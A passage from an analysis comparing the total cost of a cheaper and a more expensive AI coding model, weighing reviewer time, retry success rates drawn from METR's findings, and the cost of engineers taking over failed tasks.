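| None | $5.00 | $13.33 |
| 3 minutes | $12.50 | $18.33 |
| 10 minutes | $30.00 | $30.00 |
| 20 minutes | $55.00 | $46.67 |

The cheaper model has a much lower price, and it is the better choice if reviews are quick or an automatic check is reliable enough to replace them. Once a review takes more than ten minutes, the expensive model costs less overall because reviewers waste less time on its work.

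The success rates in this calculation should come from reviewers' decisions, not from benchmark tests. If reviewers' acceptance rates are half the test pass rates for both models, the break-even point stays at ten minutes. But if the figures above are test results, and reviewers accept 15% of the cheap model's changes and 30% of the expensive one's, it falls to four minutes. METR's study can't show which case is closer to the truth for a Chinese model, and CAISI's cost comparison leaves out failed attempts.

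Trying again may not rescue the cheap model. louismegatron argues that Chinese models can match the leading American ones on METR's tasks "by simply running twice", and still cost less. If attempts were independent, n attempts would succeed at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

so a model with a 50% success rate would reach 75% in two attempts. But METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. If it solves the inconsistent third half the time, its success rate is 50% on one attempt and only 58% on two. Someone also has to recognise which attempt worked.

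If an engineer takes over each task after one failed attempt, the average cost per task is a + r + (1 − p)H, where H is the cost of the engineer's work on a task. The review cost, r, is the same for both models, so it doesn't affect the comparison. With the original invented figures, the expensive model costs $6 more per attempt and leaves the engineer 20 fewer tasks in every hundred. It saves money overall if H is above $6/0.2, or $30, which is half an hour's work at $1 a minute.

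On routine work, the two success rates may be much closer. If they were 95% and 97%, each failure would have to cost $300, or five hours of an engineer's time, for the expensive model to be worth its price.
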